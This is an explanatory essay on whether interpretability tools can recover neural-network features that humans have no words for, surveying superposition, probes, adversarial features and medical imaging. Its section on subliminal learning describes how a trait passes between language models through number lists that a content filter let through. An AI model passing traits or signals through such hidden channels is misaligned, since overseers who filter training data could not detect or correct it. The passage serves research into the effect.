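# Whether interpretability tools can recover features that humans have no names for

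## What does it mean to recover a feature, and to have a name for it?

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs its task well. Developers choose the training procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns, and they mostly do not know what it has learned. Interpretability research tries to find out, often by studying the network's internal activity.

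Interpretability researchers tend to describe what they find in familiar words. For example, they report that one part of an image model responds to dog heads, or that one part of a language model responds to French. But people built the tools, picked the data and wrote the descriptions, so the familiar words may reflect the researchers as much as the network. Experiments can settle part of the question of whether the tools can also find something nobody has a word for, but the question needs clarifying first, because "feature", "find" and "name" each have several meanings.

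### Directions and superposition

A network computes in layers. For each input, every layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of a sheet of paper to a point on it. A list of several thousand numbers is an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the arithmetic is the same. A direction is an arrow in that space.

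A feature is, roughly, a property that the network keeps track of, such as being in French. It is linearly represented if its strength can be read along a single direction, by multiplying the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products. With h for the activation and φ for the direction, this total is φ·h, and a large total means that the feature is strongly present. If every feature works this way, h is approximately a sum α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each α is the strength of one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known example from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside language models. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

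Researchers dispute how far this holds. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong hypothesis, that directions are the best account of all concepts, from a weak one, that they are the best account of some. They find decent support for the weak hypothesis but enough counterexamples to the strong one that they call linearity a useful approximation. Elhage and colleagues remark that linearity concerns only the step from features to activations, and that the feature itself can be a very complicated function of the input. This matters more for the question about names, because it means a feature can lie along a single direction and still be something no person would recognise.

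Superposition is the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, rather than giving each feature its own axis. For example, a layer with only two numbers can store three features ("the text is in French", "the text is a recipe", "the text contains computer code"). Each feature can be drawn on a sheet of paper as an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with 120 degrees between neighbouring arrows. When a French novel comes in, the activation lies exactly along the French arrow. Reading along that arrow gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −½, the cosine of 120 degrees. The correct readings are 1, 0 and 0. A standard operation in neural networks, the ReLU, corrects both errors by replacing every negative number with zero.

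A French recipe is represented less accurately, because the two arrows add up to one that points midway between them, and "French" and "recipe" each read ½ instead of 1. If the recipe also contains computer code, the three arrows cancel and nothing is left. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and two rarely occur together.

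Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn arrangements of this kind. They trained networks to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When five features were almost always present, a two-dimensional layer kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the layer kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best layout is a triangle, which gives each feature two thirds of a dimension. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

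Superposition would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. In the triangle, each of the layer's two numbers responds to more than one feature, and neurons in real networks often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition would also mean that a large model can hold many more features than anyone has thought to list. It remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work by Lecomte and others showing that neurons that respond to several features can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

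Researchers use two tools to search activations for features. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen label, such as "noun" or "verb", from a model's activations. If it predicts the label well on new inputs, the activations carry information about that label. Dictionary learning looks, without using labels, for a large set of directions such that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. Researchers mostly do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network whose learned units, called latents, each have a direction.

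*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) contrasts probing, where the researcher supplies the concept in advance, with dictionary learning, where the concept is supposed to emerge from the activations. Human vocabulary therefore enters a probe through the labels, but it enters dictionary learning later, when someone looks at a latent and tries to say what it stands for.

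### What counts as a feature

Elhage and colleagues found "feature" surprisingly hard to define. They considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but thought this was too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem like features while "cat plus car" seems like a mixture of two features.

A more natural definition is that a feature is a property of the input that humans can understand. All the standard examples fit this definition, and it is still in use. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines features as human-interpretable properties that activations encode, even though it studies antibody models, where one might expect a few useful properties to be unfamiliar. Even Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether features must be human-interpretable. They write that a concept need not have a natural human description, and that networks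 may contain concepts for which people lack the vocabulary. A page later they reserve "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts, but then give a formal definition without that condition.

The human-understandable definition settles the question before anyone has run an experiment. If features are by definition things that people understand, then interpretability tools can recover only features that people understand. If a tool isolated a direction that strongly affected a model's output but that no one could make sense of, the direction would not count as a feature, so no result could ever be evidence that tools recover features people don't understand. Elhage and colleagues recognized this problem. If AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on a chemical structure new to science, people might well not understand it at first, and it would be odd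 to deny that it was a feature.

They preferred to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear repeatedly in capable vision models. This definition doesn't depend on human understanding, but its proposers admit that it is "slightly circular". A forum post, *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, objects that it only moves the question to what such a network would dedicate a neuron to. The definition also refers to a network that may not exist, so a researcher can't use it to check whether a direction she has found is a feature of her model.

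A third approach defines a feature by how the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature as a match between some aspect of a model's internals and an outside condition that the model exploits in doing its task. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) surveys the objects that researchers call features (neurons, directions, parts of circuits) and finds one thing in common, that a researcher can intervene on all of them. The researcher changes the activation, for instance by adding or removing a direction, and observes what the model does, which doesn't require a word for the property. Only this definition leaves the question about names open and also provides a way to investigate it, so "feature" here means a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents and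 uses, whether or not a person can name it.

Defining a feature as something the model uses sets a demanding standard. A probe that reads "French" off an activation shows that the information is there, but further work has to show that the model uses it. Many papers, including *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), call every latent of a sparse autoencoder a feature and leave open how latents relate to human concepts. Under the definition by use, researchers still have to find out whether a given latent matches a feature of the model.

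People use "feature" both for a direction inside the model and for the property in the world that it represents, such as being a dog's head. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, collects passages in which the same authors switch between the two uses. Philosophers call the internal thing the vehicle and the represented property the content. Interpretability tools recover vehicles, but names refer to contents, so a researcher can identify a vehicle without knowing what its content is.

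### Recovering, describing, understanding

Recovering a feature means isolating it from the activations so that one can measure it and test whether the model uses it. Describing it means finding words that let someone predict when it will be active, or what it does. Understanding requires more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. For a single feature, that would include knowing how the rest of the computation uses it.

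Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model and numbers it 4017. She can measure it on any text, and removing it worsens the model's predictions on certain documents. She has recovered a feature, although she cannot say what those documents share. Months later she notices that they are all insurance policies, and that the direction is active on clauses that take back something promised earlier. She can now describe the feature, but she still may not know how later layers use it, or what the model would do with it in a kind of contract absent from its training data.

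"4017" was already a name in a minimal sense. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) want researchers to coin new words for machine concepts, but they note that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it. Anyone can attach a label to any recovered feature, so the interesting question is whether people already had the concept that the label now refers to.

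### Two overlapping circles

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of that paper, draws the space of human concepts, H, and the space of machine concepts, M, as two overlapping circles. The overlap, H∩M, contains the concepts that people and machines share, H−M those that only people have, and M−H those that only machines have. In a Stanford lecture, *Model Interpretability & Editing*, Kim (2023) put "this dog is fluffy" on the human side, as something everyone understands, and "move 37" on the machine side. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised the best human players, and AlphaGo won the game and the match. Hewitt and colleagues tentatively suggest that some general pattern behind the move may belong in M−H.

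The picture of two overlapping sets, H and M, is useful but imprecise. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which applies it to the chess program AlphaZero, uses H for roughly everything humans know and M for everything the machine knows, but knowing something is not the same as having a concept of it. Hewitt and colleagues also expect that most concepts that appear to be shared would turn out, on inspection, to differ. Their example is a unit that tracked positive and negative sentiment in text reasonably well on a standard test. They would rather call its concept sentiment-M than sentiment, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in systematic ways. If they are right, a researcher may give a familiar name to an unfamiliar feature that a tool has found.

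The boundary of H, the set of concepts humans have, is the hardest part to define. It changes greatly depending on whether "having" a concept means having a word for it, being able to follow a description of it, or merely being able to learn it.

### Degrees of namelessness

A feature is named if a word or short phrase for it already exists. Beyond that, things get harder by degrees.

Some properties can be described even though a language has no word for them. English has no word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, which Hewitt and colleagues gloss as warmth, coziness and sometimes friendship in a social setting. An English speaker who has read the gloss can pick out a *gezellig* evening fairly well, so the missing word is only an inconvenience.

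Other properties can't be described well enough to identify them, but people can learn to recognize them from examples. A friend's voice on the telephone is one such property. "Low and slightly hoarse" fits thousands of people. A stranger couldn't pick the voice out of a crowd from any list of adjectives, but could after a few calls. "Anna's voice" is a good label for it, but someone who has never heard her can't learn from it what she sounds like.

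Then there are properties that people can neither describe nor learn from examples. A tracking dog can follow one person's scent across a field that many others have walked over. Its handler has no word for the difference between the scents, cannot describe it, and could not learn to smell it from any number of samples. He can still use it by following the dog. A chemist with good enough instruments might one day describe the difference, so whether a property belongs in this group depends on who is studying it and what equipment they have.

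Writers who agree that machines have unfamiliar concepts may mean different kinds of concepts. Hewitt and colleagues grant that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They argue for new words on grounds of convenience. Without the word "house", people could still talk about houses, but at tiresome length, and they could not build words like "houseboat". Barez and colleagues go further and allow for concepts that have no natural human description.

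The meaning of the claim "interpretability tools find only human concepts" depends on what counts as a human concept. If a human concept is one with an existing word, a single recovered feature that takes a paragraph to explain refutes the claim. That would be a modest discovery, since people often explain things they have no single word for.

If a human concept is one that people can describe, then a feature that isn't a human concept must be one that the model demonstrably uses and whose activity no description predicts. Failure to find a description is hard to interpret, because the people writing the descriptions may have given up too early, or the direction the tool found may be a by-product of the tool rather than a feature of the model.

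If a human concept is anything that people could learn, the claim becomes very hard to refute, because the only evidence against it would be a failure to teach someone a concept, and a better teacher might have succeeded. If people learned a machine concept from examples but nobody could put it into words, that would refute the claim about description but be consistent with the claim about learning. Under any of these definitions, a tool that has returned only familiar concepts so far may have done so because the model it searched had no others.

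## Do models use features for which people have no names?

A network may recognize the same objects as people without using the same concepts. People recognize objects in photographs with the help of concepts such as "wheel" and "fur", and some researchers infer that networks that recognize those objects must have developed these concepts too. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds this inference widespread in machine learning and doubts it. In his example, a network has to tell sweaters from shoes. It could use the shapes that define the two, or pleats and laces, as a person might. It could also use a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or something peculiar to the collection of photographs, such as the background. Any of these would reduce the network's errors, which is all that training selects for.

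Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn a mixture. Developers can reuse parts of a network trained on one image task for another task and get excellent results, which they couldn't do if the network had learned only the quirks of one dataset. This is evidence that networks learn general concepts, but not that those concepts are human ones. He speculates that the concepts useful for prediction probably include many more that people don't use than that they do. He doesn't count them, and it is hard to see how anyone could. His claim that networks do rely on concepts people don't use rests mainly on a 2019 experiment.

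### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. In a photograph, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations work by adding patterns that people can't see but that correlate with the wrong class in ordinary photographs. They called these patterns non-robust features. Researchers had previously tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations.

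They define a feature without reference to people, as any function f that assigns a number to each image x. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means f tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image, and a useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. "Has a tail" is robust, because small changes to pixels can't remove a tail.

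To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For a picture of a dog, for example, they might pick the class "cat" at random, adjust the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat, and relabel it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a network trained normally.

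The alterations may have added faint traces of a visible cat. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh which found that such leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy. Their second version of the experiment controls for this better. They changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labelled a frog. A network that relied on what people see would learn to call dogs frogs, and would then fail on ordinary photographs. The new network still scored 43.7 per cent on them. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection, the first version of the experiment gave 87.9 per cent and the second 64.4, against 96.6 with normal training.

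So the altered pictures contained something that networks can use to classify images and that also occurs in ordinary photographs of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such unseen features exist, but they didn't isolate any one of them.

It is less clear how strange these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small but highly predictive parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, someone who isolated a non-robust feature might find it easy to describe.

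### Artefact or pattern?

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that networks may be detecting predictive features that people find inscrutable. He asks whether these features are patterns worth studying or artefacts of the way networks process images. Such artefacts would be like lens flare, the bright discs that appear in a photograph taken towards the sun. The discs come from light interacting with the lens, and nothing in the scene has their shape. But they are not exactly errors, since someone who understands the optics can use them to work out where the sun was.

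One way to tell the two apart is to test whether a pattern also works on other networks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiments and confirmed the basic result. For each network they attacked, they also trained four more from different random starting points and checked whether an altered image changed the output of those four. If it didn't, they attributed the failure to a blind spot of the attacked network. Such blind spots accounted for a sizable share of the adversarial images at the smallest alterations, while larger alterations mostly exploited patterns that the other networks also used.

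Crawford and colleagues then flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95.1 per cent of the time, while images designed to fool only one network went back to the correct label 85.7 per cent of the time. Training a network on these single-network images with their wrong labels doesn't teach it to classify ordinary photographs. Adversarial examples can therefore exploit either patterns in the data or blind spots in a particular network.

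This still does not answer Buckner, because the five networks had the same architecture and training procedure and so could all produce the same artifacts. A harder test is to change the way the network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made images containing only non-robust features and gave them to four learning methods. One was the usual training with labels, and the other three learn without labels, by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. For each method, they measured how accurately a simple classifier could sort images using what the network had learned, as a fraction of the accuracy reached after training on the raw images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest fraction among the four methods was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust features. On a harder collection, the lowest fraction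 with non-robust features was 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker plants in training images to trigger a chosen label.

The comparison goes too far, because a planted mark doesn't occur in ordinary photographs and learning it wouldn't help a network classify them. The networks of Ilyas and colleagues did classify ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues do, however, undermine the idea that any capable learner would pick up these features.

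Whether Buckner's worry matters depends on whether the feature is meant to describe the model or the world. If a model relies on a processing artefact, anyone trying to predict the model has to take that artefact into account, though it might not teach them anything about cats.

### Race and sex in medical images

Medical imaging provides examples that involve real patients and predictions that experts have tried hard to explain. Radiologists generally believe that a scan gives no sign of a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category distinct from genetic ancestry. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent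 to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on x-rays, and they still performed well on datasets they had not been trained on.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. Diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. Bone density differs somewhat between groups on average, but when they removed the bone information from chest x-rays, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. The networks still performed well when the images were filtered until a person could make out no anatomy. In most cases they did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. The researchers could not identify any property of the images that explained the result.

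The network predicts "race", a human word, and people supplied the labels, but the thing in the image that the network responds to has no name. The network may also be responding to more than one thing. Gichoya and colleagues concede that many weak cues added together could be partly responsible, and each of those cues might be ordinary.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* supports this more ordinary reading for a different kind of scan, ultrasound videos of the heart. The study's network predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. It predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not carry over well. Experiments suggest that it was predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. The study shows that a network can predict race without detecting any sign of race itself, but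 it doesn't explain the x-ray result, which did carry over and held up in tests of the obvious alternative explanations.

Researchers have got further with the retina. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. In 2018 Poplin and others reported a network that could tell with an AUC of 0.97. In 2020 Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated this result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues then trained another network for the task, described in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches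 in ophthalmology*, it was right 86.5 per cent of the time, and 78.6 per cent on photographs from an outside source.

The review adds that the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina, was important for this network's predictions, and that a different network relied on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Neither finding yet describes what in those regions indicates sex. But Dieck and colleagues were responding to a paper about signs of sex that people could use in these photographs, so the feature may have lacked a description only because researchers hadn't looked for one.

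Other predictions surprised doctors too. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that predict smoking and blood pressure from retinal photographs, and patients' reported pain from knee x-rays. In all these cases, researchers chose the label because they already cared about it. If networks also detect properties of the retina that correspond to nothing in a patient's records, this kind of study would not reveal them.

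### Owls in number sequences

Patterns that people can't see also occur in text. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one language model to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. A researcher instructs one model, the teacher, to love owls and has it continue lists of numbers. A filter removes any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators. The researcher trains a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student names the owl more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

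The effect depends heavily on the set-up. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on to a model's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. In one experiment, the add-on raised the rate at which a student answered "wolf" from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent, but the rate fell to 12.9 per cent when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training. Transfer was weaker when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

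Cloud and colleagues also found that teacher and student had to start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as if it were a random network. On this account, the link between owls and particular numbers arises by chance from one model's weights, so the same numbers would not be linked to owls in a model with different weights.

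That requirement now looks too strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied small models that had not been trained as chat assistants, and found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. They also found transfer when they trained all the weights. But transfer was usually much weaker between different models. Among students that ended up favouring the animal more than any untreated student did, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they were models of the same design that differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data.

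Subliminal learning passes on a trait largely through a direction that people can name, so it is not proof that models share a vocabulary hidden from people. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared a teacher model's activations with and without an instruction to love an animal, and found that the instruction mostly amounts to adding one fixed vector. If the animal is an owl, for example, the vector makes the model talk about owls and, as a side effect, changes which numbers it produces. Training a student model on those numbers gives it a closely aligned vector. When the researchers reset the student's activations along that one direction to their original values, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) even identifies the acquired trait by comparing the change in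 the student's weights with directions for ordinary words.

The second finding is that the frequencies of the numbers can transmit some of the preference. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's 10,000 replies, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In one family of small models, these lists transferred 40 to 92 per cent as much of the preference as the teacher's real lists did, and in another family 5 to 36 per cent. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect, so frequencies can't explain the whole effect. Where frequencies do carry the signal, a researcher can write it down as a table, but nobody reading the table would connect it with owls.

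Blank and colleagues also added random, meaningless vectors to a teacher model's activations, and student models learned those too. So a direction can consistently affect what a model writes without corresponding to any property that someone could discover and name.

### Reasons to expect the same concepts

The evidence so far consists of isolated oddities, and a model could have many of these while sharing most of its concepts with people. Several researchers have argued that we should expect this overlap because models and people learn about the same world.

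Huh, Cheung and colleagues make one version of the argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), where they claim that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learned from images and another from text. The fifth number in one model's activation has nothing to do with the fifth number in another's, so they compare neighbours instead. They give a vision model about a thousand pictures and a language model the captions. For each picture, they find the ten others whose activations are closest to its own, and they do the same for its caption. If a picture and its caption share three of their ten neighbours, the pair scores 0.3. The alignment of the two models is the average score across all pairs.

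Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates weak alignment or strong alignment with some noise. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity measures also rise with network size, whether or not the networks have more in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about which inputs are close together remained.

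John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries of it more useful than others. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, capture nearly everything about it that matters from a distance. Wentworth expects many kinds of minds and machines to arrive at the same summaries, including most everyday human concepts.

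Wentworth and David Lorell formalize part of this in *Natural Latents* (2025). They imagine two observers who make the same predictions about some data but explain the data with different hidden variables, and ask when one observer's variable must translate into the other's. Suppose Ruth and Ben each watch two long runs of tosses of a bent coin. Once Ruth knows the value of her variable, the first run doesn't help her predict the second. Ben can work out the value of his variable from either run alone. Ruth's variable then determines Ben's, because Ben's value is something the two runs have in common, and they have nothing left in common once Ruth's variable is fixed. The coin's bias very nearly has both properties. Anyone else whose variable has both must also have the bias, perhaps under another name.

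The argument works, but it assumes that the observers make the same predictions, and the networks of Gichoya and colleagues could predict race from x-rays when radiologists couldn't. Information about race was in nearly every part of the x-ray, much as information about a coin's bias is in every long run of tosses, yet the radiologists had no concept for what the networks were detecting. The theorem gives no reason to expect people and machines to share concepts when the machines can predict things that people can't.

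Agreement between models is also weak evidence that people share their features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on their relabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those pictures. This suggests that the networks had all learned similar non-robust features, which people can't see.

Models can differ even over a concept that has a name. Blank and colleagues took two language models, found each one's vector for traits such as loving a certain animal, and tested whether adding it helped the model predict number lists that the other model had written with the same trait. For one of the two models, it made the predictions worse. Both models can talk about the animal, but the concept has different side effects in each. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' suspicion that concepts that seem shared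 would turn out to differ on close inspection.

Hewitt and colleagues also reply to the general expectation that larger models will close the gap by themselves. They grant that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people. But they expect adversarial examples to persist, and they note that nobody can yet explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer. Their main point is that the gap will widen if machines come to do things that no person can, because people "do not yet know how to do what we can't".

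That last step needs more support than they give it. A pocket calculator does long division better than any person, yet it has no concepts its designers lacked. Likewise, a program might beat a champion by looking further ahead with familiar concepts. To show that superhuman ability comes with new concepts, researchers have to extract one from a machine and examine it, as some have tried to do with the chess program AlphaZero.

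## Can a probe find anything its designer did not label?

A probe is the simplest tool for extracting a concept from a network. To build one, a researcher chooses a rule y(x) that labels every input x. If she is interested in French, y(x) could be 1 for French texts and 0 for English ones. She runs the texts through the model and saves the activation h(x) that one layer computes for each. She fits a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum w·h(x) is high when the label is 1 and low when it is 0. She tests the probe on texts she did not use to fit it. If it works on those, she changes activations along w and observes what the model does.

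In an example with invented numbers, suppose each activation in a layer has two values, near (3, 1) for French texts and near (1, 2) for English texts. The researcher uses the difference between these averages, (2, −1), as w. Then w·h is about 5 for a French text and about 0 for an English one, so she can count anything above 2.5 as French. To intervene, she adds w to the activation of an English text, which turns (1, 2) into (3, 1). If the model then continues the text in French, its later layers respond to this direction. If it continues in English, the probe has found information that the model may not be using.

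The held-out texts matter so much because activations in real layers have thousands of numbers. With 4,000 numbers per activation and 1,000 texts, some choice of w will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

### Labels that don't come from concepts

Sharkey and colleagues conclude that probes can identify only concepts that researchers were already looking for, because researchers must define a concept precisely before they can label data with it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a similar warning about methods that rely on human concepts. Most probing in practice starts from such concepts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which proposes studying the distinctions that models draw for themselves, lists what researchers usually look for: refusal, truthfulness, sentiment,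 deception and other properties people had already defined.

But the labels y(x), the zeros and ones used to fit w, can come from a measurement instead of a concept. A hospital could label each scan by whether the patient returned within a year. Someone has to decide to measure that, but nobody needs any idea of what in the scan predicts it. Gichoya and colleagues' x-ray networks, for example, predicted race from something nobody could identify.

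The labels can also come from another model. Suppose a researcher labels x-rays with the output of one of those networks and trains a probe on a different network that learned only to detect pneumonia. If the probe predicts the labels on new x-rays, the pneumonia network's activations carry information about whatever the other network detects, even though nobody can say what that is.

Researchers can even label activations by what happens when they copy them from one run of a model into another, which is called patching. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to predict which ones can be patched successfully. Whether a patch works is a measured fact about the model, and no everyday concept covers what the successful activations have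 in common.

The limit that Sharkey and colleagues describe is real, but it applies only to features people can't label, which leaves out some that they can label but can't name. It is still severe, because a probe will miss any feature that tracks none of the labels a researcher tries, and she can't try them all. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign zeros and ones to 1,000 texts, a number with 302 digits. Even when a probe trained on outcomes succeeds, it gives her a direction but doesn't tell her what the direction represents.

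### Can the probe do the work itself?

When a probe for nouns succeeds, it is at least plausible that the language model represents nouns. There is no similar reason to think a model represents an arbitrary labelling rule, and probes can learn such rules surprisingly well.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can learn labels that the model itself never learned. They first trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. For a control task, they then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo couldn't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing the word in the activation and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's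 selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe, which only computes weighted totals, scored 97.2 per cent on real grammatical tags and 71.2 on the made-up ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a gap of 4.5. The extra layer added a tenth of a point on the real tags and more than 20 points on the made-up ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind did slightly better on the made-up version than on the real one.

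Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first-layer probes may be more accurate only because individual words are easier to recognize in that layer.

A probe can predict randomly assigned tags on new sentences with 92.8 per cent accuracy, even though the model has no feature that corresponds to them. A random assignment is a labelling rule that nobody has a word for, so a probe's accuracy on such a rule is not enough to show that the model has an unnamed feature.

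*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe just memorizes each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap, its selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the activations make a rule easy to learn, a short message is enough. A flexible probe might eventually learn a hard rule just as accurately, but the message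 would be longer.

Whatever the measure, the control has to rule out the shortcut that the probe might take. In the patching study, patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the chain of thought than with later ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed their shuffled controls. The average gain in AUC, the ranking measure that Gichoya and colleagues used, was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The activations therefore contain information about patching success besides position, though other shortcuts may remain.

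### Correlated properties and removal

A probe can also detect real information in a model's activations that is not the property named by its label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this happened with truth. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes fail in basic ways, for instance on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the probes might have picked up properties that were only correlated with truth in the training data.

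The standard way to check whether the model uses a direction is to remove it. The researcher subtracts the part of each activation that lies along w, so that w·h becomes 0 for every input. In the two-number example, this turns the French activation (3, 1) into (1, 2), the activation that English texts already have. If the model then gets worse at predicting French but not English, it was probably using the direction. Sharkey and colleagues list such erasure methods among several ways to connect a probe's direction with the model's behaviour. They think a successful probe should be used only to suggest hypotheses for such experiments to test.

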